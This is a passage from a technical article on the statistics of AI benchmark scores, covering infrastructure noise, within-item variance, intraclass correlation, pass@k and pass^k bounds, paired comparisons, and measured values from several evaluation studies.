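Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measured how much one such condition can affect scores. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, didn't match those on the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing infrastructure, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Each task ran in a container, an isolated software environment with its own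 allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then tried six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the Claude model, tasks and scaffold the same. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended allowance and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

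The drop in infrastructure errors explains only part of the gain, though Anthropic considers it the main cause. Up to three times the allowance, success rates changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

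The memory limit therefore changed the success rates of particular items as well as the average. If a model used the memory-intensive method in 70% of its attempts at a task, a limit too low for that method would cap its success rate on the task at 30%.

Whether a limit like this breaks independence depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure performance only in that exact setup, the limit is part of the definition of p_i, and the results can still be independent. But people often compare scores from different organizations without knowing what hardware each one used. For them, the limit is an unknown that affects every result in the run.

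The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems with different amounts of memory, and providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company also noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but it did not measure this formally. It suggested running evaluations at several times and on several days, and treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with skepticism unless the setups are known to match.

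Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since reduced the problem. According to Anthropic, version 4.0 has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory and processing power, though the choice of container system may still affect a few tasks.

Some faults affect only part of a run. If items 301 to 340 all fail on a benchmark where the model usually passes 60%, the likely explanation is an outage, since 40 independent failures in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The order of the results then shows that the success rate changed during the run, but not which items are hard. We can detect this change only because we know the order of the attempts.

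### How many attempts evaluators make now

The remaining condition, one attempt per item, holds less often in late 2026 than it used to. Anthropic's card, dated September 1, reports averages over five attempts per item unless it specifies another number. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic made 10 attempts per task with Mythos 5.1 and 15 with each of three other Claude models. It made 16 attempts at each problem in a theoretical physics test and four in a test of research mathematics. The public leaderboards that the card cites use five attempts for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and three for a related set of scientific tasks.

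Google reports averages over multiple trials for smaller benchmarks, which suggests that it may run larger ones only once. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run.

Artificial Analysis gives the number of attempts for every evaluation in version 5.0.1 of its index:

| Evaluation | Items | Attempts per item | Marking |
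|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | accuracy and hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | right or wrong |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | partial credit |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | rating based partly on comparisons between models |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | tests and a list of criteria |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | pass or fail |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | pass or fail |
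| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | pass only if all criteria are met |
| CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | right or wrong |

Five of the nine evaluations use repeated attempts, but they are small. The four that use a single attempt contain 4,748 of the 5,156 items (92%) and make up 45% of the index by weight. HLE-Diamond and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience come closest to meeting the conditions of the proof, with one attempt and a simple mark per question. They cover 4,000 questions and account for 20% of the index.

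This pattern makes sense if the aim is a precise average. For a single attempt at each of 3,000 questions, the standard error is at most 0.9 percentage points. For 66 tasks, it can reach 6.2 points, so there is more reason to repeat them. Google likewise says it averages over trials to reduce variance. But learning how success rates vary between items requires a second attempt, however large the benchmark is and however precise its average.

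Repeating attempts doesn't help readers much if the evaluator publishes only the average. Anthropic made 990 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Claude Fable 5.1, but a reader who sees only the score of 55.8% can't tell whether the model has the same success rate on every task or almost always solves some and almost always fails the others. That requires the results for each item, or a summary of how they vary. The card gives a brief summary for Terminal-Bench-Science, where a given model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

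Princeton researchers criticize single-run accuracy on fixed benchmarks as a "misleadingly narrow view of capability" and recommend repeating identical tasks. They found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently.

### Asking the same question again

In tests of people, one attempt per item is often unavoidable, because a second attempt measures memory as well as ability. Wang compares this to medicine, where doctors can't undo a treatment and try it again on the same patient in the same condition.

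To give a language model a second attempt at an item, the evaluator only has to open a new conversation, restore any files or accounts that an agent changed, and make sure the software doesn't return a saved response. The second attempt then has the same success rate as the first, as long as the model and setup haven't changed. A single run can't show how success rates vary between items because it includes only one attempt at each, but the evaluator can usually make another.

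## What a single-run score leaves undetermined

A single-run score is still a sound estimate of a model's average success rate, and its usual error bar is valid for generalized accuracy, one of the two targets. Conclusions about benchmark accuracy, repeated use or how failures are distributed across items depend on how much success rates vary between items, and a single run can only set limits on them.

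### The average and its error bar

The single-run score is an unbiased estimate of μ, which means that it is neither too high nor too low on average. Each mark has variance μ(1 − μ), so the average of N independent marks has a standard error of

**√(μ(1 − μ)/N)**.

Because μ(1 − μ) = σ² + w, this formula covers both the random choice of items and the randomness of the attempts. A 60% score on 500 items therefore has the same standard error, 2.2 points, in the equal, mixed and polarised cases. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends publishing this standard error with every score.

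The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from the wider population, but real benchmarks only roughly meet this condition. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, for example, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the newest problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, rather than on a random sample.

If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so the ten marks contain less information than marks on ten unrelated questions. Anthropic found that standard errors that account for such groups can be more than three times as large as those from the simple formula. One run is enough to calculate these standard errors, because the calculation needs only each item's mark and group.

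### Error bars for a fixed set of items

For benchmark accuracy, the items stay the same and only the attempts vary. The correct standard error is therefore

**√(w/N)**.

With 500 items and an average of 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points in the equal case, 1.3 in the mixed case and zero in the polarised case. One run can't determine w, so it can't determine this standard error, but it does give an upper limit because w is never larger than μ(1 − μ). An error bar from the usual formula is therefore wide enough for benchmark accuracy, but it may be much wider than necessary.

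A polarised model, which always passes or always fails any given item, gets the same score on every run. Ye (2026) points out in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that a method designed for the wider population of items would still put an error bar on that score.

NIST's comparison of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy shows the same effect with real models. The agency calculated 95% intervals in several ways for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this method's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. More attempts per question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy somewhat, and a mixed model narrowed them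 further but required extra assumptions.

Repeating the benchmark can also make error bars worse if the evaluator treats all the marks as independent. Suppose a model in the mixed case makes five attempts at each of 500 items. Treating the results as 2,500 independent marks gives a standard error of 0.98 points. This is too small for generalized accuracy, where the correct figure is 1.88 points because there are still only 500 different items, and too large for benchmark accuracy, where the correct figure is 0.57 points.

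Zhou and colleagues measured this mistake in their own data, which had five attempts at each of 99 problems. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. With only one attempt per problem, there is nothing to pool, and the usual interval for new problems is correct.

### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the items stay the same. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and a recommended setting above zero. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

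Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest range, scoring 60.6% in one run and 66.6% in another. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may only reflect a lucky run.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was larger at temperature zero for four of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and did not change for the other two. Ten runs are enough to estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases could be due to chance. The standard deviations at temperature zero ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points.

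A small difference between two attempts at the same task can decide the result. In two attempts at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first attempt searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

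However, the scores varied less than they would have if every task had the same chance of success. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature. If it had a 63.5% chance on every task, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.635 × 0.365/500), or 2.15 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.1 points, about half that.

Every run uses the same 500 tasks, so only w makes the score vary from run to run, not differences between tasks. The standard deviation was about half what the equal case predicts, which makes the variance about a quarter. This suggests that w was about a quarter of μ(1 − μ) and that the other three quarters lay between tasks. Devstral-2 must have had many tasks that it nearly always solved or nearly always failed. This estimate is rough, since with ten runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.0 points,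 and the results for individual tasks would give a better one. But in all twelve configurations, the scores varied less than the equal case predicts.

Someone with only one of these Devstral-2 runs would calculate an error bar of about ±4.2 points. That is the right width for predicting the model's performance on other software issues of the same kind, but roughly twice as wide as it should be for estimating performance on these 500.

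### Passing at least once and passing every time

Users often care about more than one attempt. A programmer may let an agent try a task five times and keep a version that passes the tests. A company that uses an agent to issue refunds needs it to get the same kind of request right every time. *pass@k* measures the first kind of performance, as the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and *pass^k* measures the second, as the chance that all k attempts pass. Both are averages over items. An item with success rate p fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

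pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k] and pass^k = E[p^k].

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent.

For k above 1, both formulas contain powers of p that a single run can't determine. The average still limits them. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p^k is never larger than p, so pass^k is at most μ. The lower limit comes from Jensen's inequality: for a curve that bends upwards, such as p^k, the average height of the curve is at least its height at the average. So pass^k is at least μ^k. The same argument applied to failures shows that the chance of k failures in a row lies between (1 − μ)^k and 1 − μ. Therefore

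**μ^k ≤ pass^k ≤ μ** and **μ ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k**.

Knowing only μ, we cannot narrow these ranges further, because the equal case reaches one end of each range and the polarised case reaches the other. If a model averages 60%, its pass@5 could be anywhere from 60% to 99%, and its pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%.

| Case, with an average of 60% | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
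| Equal | 99% | 8% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Mixed | 76% | 43% | 81% | 37% |
| Polarised | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Singh and Singh (2026) prove a more general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If q is the chance that n attempts at a random item all fail, then the chance that a larger number of attempts, k, all fail lies between q^(k/n) and q. When n = 1, q is 1 − μ, and this gives the range for pass@k above. Predicting pass@k for k greater than n remains a problem even when n is large.

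It is easy to assume, without noticing, that every item has the same success rate. Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k with an agent that has a 75% success rate per attempt, and so a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of passing three times in a row. That is correct for a single task. If 75% is the average over a benchmark, 42% is the lowest possible value of pass^3, and the true value could be as high as 75%. The guide also describes pass@k approaching 100% and pass^k falling to 0% by the tenth attempt. If the agent always passed some items and always failed the rest, neither measure would change with k.

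Bjarnason and colleagues could estimate both measures because they had ten attempts at every task. For each task, they calculated the share of possible groups of five attempts that contained at least one pass, and the share that contained only passes. For example, if an agent passed a task in two of its ten attempts, 78% of the groups would contain at least one pass and none would contain only passes. The table compares their results with the limits that the average alone would give.

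| Configuration | Average | Possible pass@5 | Measured pass@5 | Possible pass^5 | Measured pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 34–88% | 52.9% | 0.5–34% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 64–99% | 76.2% | 10–64% | 49.1% |

The measured values are well inside the limits, so neither limit would have been a good estimate. For Devstral-2, assuming that every task had the same success rate would have given a pass^5 of 10%, and assuming that the agent always solves the same tasks would have given 64%. The real figure was almost five times the lower estimate.

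Agents with similar averages can also gain very different amounts from retries. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 at temperature zero averaged 35.4%, one point more than DeepSWE-preview. With five attempts, Devstral-2 solved about 60% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 53%, a gap of about seven points that would not have been visible from single-run scores.

Consistency seems to depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained 24.9 points from retries, the most of all twelve configurations. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more consistent, because Devstral-2 gained less in nano-agent than DeepSWE-preview did in R2E-Gym, but those two configurations differ in scaffold as well as model.

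The average also does not determine how many items a model "can solve". Ye distinguishes the share of problems a model ever solves from the share it solves at least half the time. With an average of 60%, the share with any chance of success could be anything from 60% to 100%, and the share with at least an even chance anything from about 20% to 100%. The latter share is close to 20% if the model is certain to pass a fifth of the items and has slightly less than an even chance on the rest. In the mixed case it is 61%.

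### Where a 1% failure rate comes from

Variation between prompts matters just as much when failures are rare. Suppose a developer tests a model once on each of 1,000 prompts and finds ten unsafe answers, a failure rate of 1%. The model might have a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, or it might always fail on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others.

If every prompt carries the same small risk, the developer needs protection that works on every answer, such as a filter that checks each one and asks for a replacement if it finds a problem. With a perfect filter and one replacement, the failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Blocking the ten prompts that failed would achieve almost nothing, because they were no more likely to fail than the other 990.

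If the model fails on the same ten prompts every time, retrying won't help. The developer should find out what those prompts have in common and then retrain the model or block requests of that kind.

A developer who wrongly assumes that the prompts that failed are riskier than the others may not notice the mistake. Suppose every prompt has a 1% risk of failure, ten prompts fail, and the developer then changes the model in a way that has no effect. Retesting those ten prompts would produce no failures about 90% of the time, so the change would appear to have worked.

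Users would also experience the two situations differently. If many offices each sent their own fixed request to the model on 250 working days a year, an equal 1% risk would mean that 92% of them saw at least one failure during the year, and most of those would see only a few. With concentrated failures, 99% of the offices would never see a failure, while the remaining 1% would see one every working day. Someone trying to misuse the model could repeat any harmful request until it worked if the risk were equal, which would take about a hundred attempts on average. If failures were concentrated, they would have to find one of the few requests that always work.

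In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts from the safety test AIRBench to the small model Gemma 3n E4B, first five times each and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers was 0.63% in both, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290.

If every prompt had carried the same 0.63% risk, about 3,500 prompts would have failed at least once in 150 attempts. If some prompts had always failed and the rest never had, about 36 would have failed. The actual number was 290, which is much closer to 36 but still includes many prompts that fail only occasionally. Some of the 290 may be grading errors, since the automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers. The average failure rate was accurate after five attempts,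 but it could not have shown which of these possibilities was true.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models also compared differently under repeated sampling than in a test with three answers per prompt at temperature zero.

A single-run score of 90% doesn't show whether an agent fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks or always fails on the same 10%. If the same tasks always fail, a company could identify them and give them to staff instead. Researchers at Princeton argue that unpredictable failures at that rate are unacceptable in an agent working alone, though moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews.

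In tests of ability, some of the items that always fail may be faulty. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is probably broken. For example, its tests may require a file in a location not given in the instructions. After one run, a broken task shows the same result as a task that the model usually solves but happened to fail.

### Comparing two models

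When two models each run once on the same items, we can compare more than their totals. Suppose model A passes 300 of 500 items and model B passes 325, a difference of 5 percentage points. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

But the models attempted the same items, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions. Suppose both models pass 265 items and both fail 140. Then A alone passes 35 and B alone passes 60, so they disagree on 95 items, or 19%. Items where they agree add nothing to the difference. If D is the share of items on which the models disagree and δ is the difference between their scores, the standard error is

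**√((D − δ²)/N)**.

Treating the two runs as unrelated samples ignores how often the models agree. Accounting for that agreement gives a standard error of √((0.19 − 0.0025)/500), or 1.9 points, so the gap of 5 points is more than two and a half standard errors. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that when the true difference is zero, the variance for each item is the disagreement rate.

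This *paired* standard error is valid for generalized accuracy whatever the spread of either model, again provided the items are randomly sampled. It requires the marks for each item, which leaderboards don't always publish. When only the totals are available, Wang suggests a rule of thumb, based on a large number of model pairs, that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference is about the same as the usual standard error of one score. At 60% on 500 items that is 2.2 points, so a difference must be at least 4.3 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, Wang puts the threshold at about 8 points for one attempt per question.

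Many leaderboard gaps are smaller than that. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with the next. Even with five attempts per problem, 12 of the 15 pairs were too close to separate, mainly because there were too few problems, and extra attempts don't change the number of problems.

For a difference in accuracy on a fixed set of N items, the correct standard error is √((w_A + w_B)/N), where w_A and w_B are the two models' within-item variances. One run of each model doesn't determine this standard error, but it can't be larger than the paired standard error. In the example, B is therefore clearly better on these 500 items as well as on similar ones. If the gap had been only 2 points, the result would have been inconclusive for similar items, and the result for these 500 would have depended on the unknown w_A and w_B. If both models were polarised, even a one-item gap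 would be a real difference on these items.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes about nine runs of each agent. Their calculation uses only the variation between runs on the same tasks, so nine runs could establish that one agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

Running each model once also can't show why two models disagree. The 95 items where their results differ might reflect lasting differences in what the models can do, or mostly luck. Two runs of a single model in the mixed case would differ on about 80 of the 500 items. So the 60 items that only B passed don't show that B can do those tasks and A can't.

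A higher average also doesn't guarantee better performance over repeated attempts. If model A always solves 60% of items and never solves the rest, while model B has a 55% chance on every item, A has the higher pass^5 (60% against 5%), but B has the higher pass@5 (98% against 60%). Single-run averages settle such comparisons only when they are very far apart. To be sure of beating a model that averages 60%, another model would need an average above 90% for pass^5 and above 99% for pass@5.

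## What a second attempt reveals, and what studies have measured

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes a large collection of coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. Someone tosses every coin twice. A quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land one of each. Half of all the tosses were heads, so the average chance of heads is about one half. We can also conclude that nearly all the coins are close to fair, because a coin with chance p of heads gives two different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. If many of the coins were biased, more of them would have landed the same way twice.

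One toss of each coin couldn't have shown this. If half the coins had two heads and the rest had two tails, about half would also have landed heads.

### Two attempts at every item

For an item with success rate p, two independent attempts both pass with probability p², both fail with probability (1 − p)², and give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over items gives

P(both pass) = E[p²] = **μ² + σ²**

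P(both fail) = E[(1 − p)²] = **(1 − μ)² + σ²**

P(results differ) = 2E[p(1 − p)] = **2w**.

If every item succeeded at the mean rate μ, the probability of passing both attempts would be μ². Any excess over μ² is the variance in success rates between items. The share of items whose result changes between attempts is twice the within-item variance, w, so we can estimate w by dividing the number of changed results by twice the number of items.

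Here are the expected counts for two runs on 500 items in the three cases that average 60%:

| Result of the two attempts | Equal | Mixed | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass twice | 180 | 260 | 300 |
| Fail twice | 80 | 160 | 200 |
| One pass, one fail | 240 | 80 | 0 |

Suppose an evaluator sees the counts in the middle column. The average success rate is (260 + 40)/500 = 0.6. The within-item variance is half of 80/500, or 0.08, and the spread is 260/500 − 0.6² = 0.16. The ICC is therefore 0.16/0.24, or 0.67. The evaluator has found the true values for the mixed case without assuming a Beta distribution.

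If the 80 changes split evenly between passes that became fails and fails that became passes, the first run has 300 passes, and 260 of those items (87%) pass again in the second run. Of the 200 items that failed the first run, 40 (20%) pass the second. The difference is 67 percentage points, which is the ICC of 0.67. For any distribution of success rates, the ICC is the chance of passing the second run after a first pass minus the chance after a first fail. It is also the ordinary correlation between the two runs' marks.

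Real counts vary by chance. The share of items that change has a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84/500), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 0.064 to 0.096 for w and about 0.60 to 0.73 for the ICC. The data easily rule out the equal case, which predicts 240 changes with a standard deviation of 11. With only 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the interval for the ICC would be much wider, from about 0.48 to 0.85.

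We can learn about the benchmark as a whole from two attempts per item, but not much about any single item. Items that pass twice have an average success rate of 92% in the mixed case and 60% in the equal case, where every item has that rate. Tian and colleagues likewise point out that a coin from their example that lands heads twice is probably still close to fair.

It takes more attempts to identify the items a model nearly always fails. Zhang and colleagues used their 50 attempts per question to look for faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They picked out 18 problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got right at most 10% of the time, even though its answers were fairly consistent. They read the problems and found that eight were mislabeled or ambiguous. In one, two people each eat four apples a day, but the official solution adds 4 and 1 instead of 4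 and 4.

### Estimates from more than two attempts

With R attempts per item, we can compare every pair of attempts at the same item. An item with c passes has R(R − 1)/2 pairs, of which c(R − c) disagree. As with two attempts, half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates p(1 − p), so the estimate of the within-item variance is

**ŵ = the average over items of c(R − c) / (R(R − 1))**.

For example, an item that passes four times out of five has four disagreeing pairs out of ten, and contributes 0.2. To estimate the spread, Zhou and colleagues start from the observed pass rates, c/R, and calculate

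**σ̂² = s² − ŵ/R**,

where s² is the variance of those pass rates between items.

The correction is necessary because an observed pass rate is the true success rate plus a chance error. For an item with success rate p, the error has variance p(1 − p)/R, which averages w/R over all items. The errors are uncorrelated with the true rates, so the two variances add:

**E[s²] = σ² + w/R**.

In the mixed case, where the true spread is 0.16, the uncorrected variance would be about 0.24 with one attempt per item, 0.20 with two, 0.176 with five and 0.168 with ten. The one-attempt figure is the total variance, μ(1 − μ).

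Adding items doesn't remove the bias. Wang showed this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five attempts per problem to estimate how much the gap between two models' success rates varies from problem to problem. Without a correction, the estimate was still typically off by 70% with a resampled set of 2,000 problems. The bias was so large because the true variation in the gap was small compared with the chance variation.

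The missing correction also changes how to interpret results from Mustahsan and colleagues. They tested models with web search on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and calculated the ICC after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 attempts per question. The estimates fell as attempts increased, from 0.797 to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest questions and from 0.428 to 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest. They concluded that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 attempts on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning.

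But their formula uses the uncorrected variance, which is too high when there are few attempts. Subtracting w/R lowers the two-attempt estimate for GPT-5 on the easiest questions to 0.774. In five of the six combinations of model and difficulty level, the corrected estimates from 2 and 64 attempts are within 0.02 of each other. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions. Most of the apparent need for more attempts therefore came from using the uncorrected variance. This barely affects the 64-attempt results, because w/64 is tiny.

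### Item results or run totals

Evaluators sometimes publish only an overall score for each run, without the marks for each item. Across runs on the same N items, these scores have variance w/N, so they can also be used to estimate w, but the estimate is much worse.

In the worked example, both runs could easily total 300. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the model's results never vary, even though the results for 80 items had changed. Wang compared estimates of this variation from run totals and from item results, using simulated data with five attempts at each of 100 items, all with a success rate of one half. Over 10,000 simulations, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from item results. The typical error was about 70% of the true value with run totals and 3% with item results. Item results give a more precise estimate because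 they provide a separate measure of variation for each of the 100 items, while the run totals provide only five numbers.

This is why the ten run totals for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified gave only a rough estimate that three quarters of the variance lay between tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues also published pass@5 and pass^5, calculated from task-level results. The difference between the two is the share of tasks that would have both passes and fails in five attempts. That share was 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent and 37% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, these figures correspond to ICCs of about 0.7 and 0.6.

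Run totals are still useful for detecting faults that affect a whole run. The formula w/N assumes that chance acts separately on each item, so totals that vary much more than it predicts suggest a shared cause. Zhang and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst of their single runs on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,187 questions in many subjects. For Ministral 8B the gap was 1.5 points, about what independent variation on each question would produce over 50 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 10 points, when chance would produce about one. Unless the 10-point figure is a misprint, something must have affected entire runs, and an estimate of w would have included the effect as if it were ordinary variation between attempts.

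The estimates also depend on the attempts at each item being independent. If a server saved its first response and returned it every time, no result would change, and the ICC would be 1 whatever the model's real success rates. Zhou and colleagues checked for some kinds of dependence by comparing pass rates between the five sets of requests. With either version of the instructions, the rates differed by at most 1.4 points, which is consistent with chance. They acknowledge that this check couldn't detect saved responses or gradual changes in a provider's service.

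### Measured values for coding problems

Zhou and colleagues have the most systematic measurements for a single benchmark. They gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode as of March 2026, then dropped one problem because one model had no response for it. Each model attempted each remaining problem five times with each of two versions of the instructions, for a total of 15,840 attempts. The temperature was 0.3 for most models, and LeetCode's own judging system marked every solution.

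With the more detailed instructions, the median ICC was 0.74 across 14 of the models. The other two were left out because their settings were inconsistent or uncontrollable. Values ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. Averaged over all 16 models, about 80% of the problems either passed all five times or failed all five times. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each problem, only about 9% would do so.

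The values for individual models are much less certain than the median. For example, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.44 to 0.71. With the shorter instructions, the median ICC was 0.77, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The intervals overlap, so this change may be due to chance.

The ICC also determines how wrong an interval is when the evaluator treats repeated attempts as independent. The interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1) × ICC) for predicting performance on new problems, and too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ICC) for repeated runs on the same problems. With five attempts (R = 5) and an ICC of 0.744, both factors are about 2, close to the medians of 2.05 and 1.96 that Zhou and colleagues measured.

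They also tested how well two attempts work by estimating each model's ICC from two attempts at a random half of the problems and comparing it with an estimate from the other half. The average difference was about 0.1. It was still 0.08 with all five attempts in both halves, so most of the disagreement came from having different problems rather than too few attempts. The estimate of the spread was positive in all 2,800 splits.

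### Measured values for agents and other tasks

Mustahsan and colleagues found a wider range. GAIA has three levels, from questions that take at most five steps to ones that need long sequences of actions with any available tools. The table shows their results for two models with web search, based on 64 attempts per question.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
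|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

They also tested eight model setups on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with search. Some of the chance variation may have come from outside the tested models, because attempts that took longer than 120 seconds counted as failures and another model, o4-mini, graded the answers.

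Zhang and colleagues tested four open models at a temperature of 0.7, with 50 attempts per question on each of four benchmarks. They didn't report ICCs, but these can be calculated from their standard errors, because the variance of a 50-attempt average is (σ² + w/50)/N. The ICCs range from about 0.22 for Ministral 8B on MuSR, which tests reasoning about written stories, to about 0.83 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro. On MuSR, the ICC was between about 0.2 and 0.35 for the three smaller models and about 0.6 for the 70B model.

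*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, reports three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the scaffold Claude Code. When a task has both passes and fails across three attempts, two of the three pairs of attempts disagree, so w is a third of the share of such tasks. Results were mixed in this way on 11 of 32 easy tasks, 12 of 41 medium tasks and 10 of 34 hard tasks. Together with the average scores, these counts imply ICCs of about 0.53, 0.53 and 0.18. The value for hard tasks is very uncertain because there are so few of them. Also, one of the three runs was not chosen at random, but because it was the complete run that most closely matched the main published results.

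Another small experiment, in *AgentLens* (2026), ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a type of user. The model always passed 15 combinations, always failed one and had mixed results on 16. That is half the benchmark, though *AgentLens* describes the variation as concentrated in a "small set of unstable points". In the LeetCode experiment, also after five attempts, the share with mixed results was only about 20%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model that the experimenters picked because its results were likely to vary.

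Models that grade answers can be very consistent, even in their mistakes, so asking such a model again will often repeat the error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports ten judgments per item from each of 21 combinations of model and instructions. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments of an item contained only as much information as one or two independent ones. It showed no clear relation to model size. These values come from comparing items that should all have received the same verdict, so they reflect how error rates differ between items.

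| Source | Task and models | Attempts per item | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | LeetCode problems, 14 models | 5 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA by level, 2 models | 64 | 0.30–0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES, 8 model setups | 64 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 benchmarks, 4 models | 50 | about 0.22–0.83 (calculated) |
| *ORAgentBench* | Optimization tasks by difficulty, 1 agent | 3 | about 0.18–0.53 (calculated) |
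| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Grading answers, 21 setups | 10 | 0.50–0.93 |

### A higher ICC doesn't always mean steadier results

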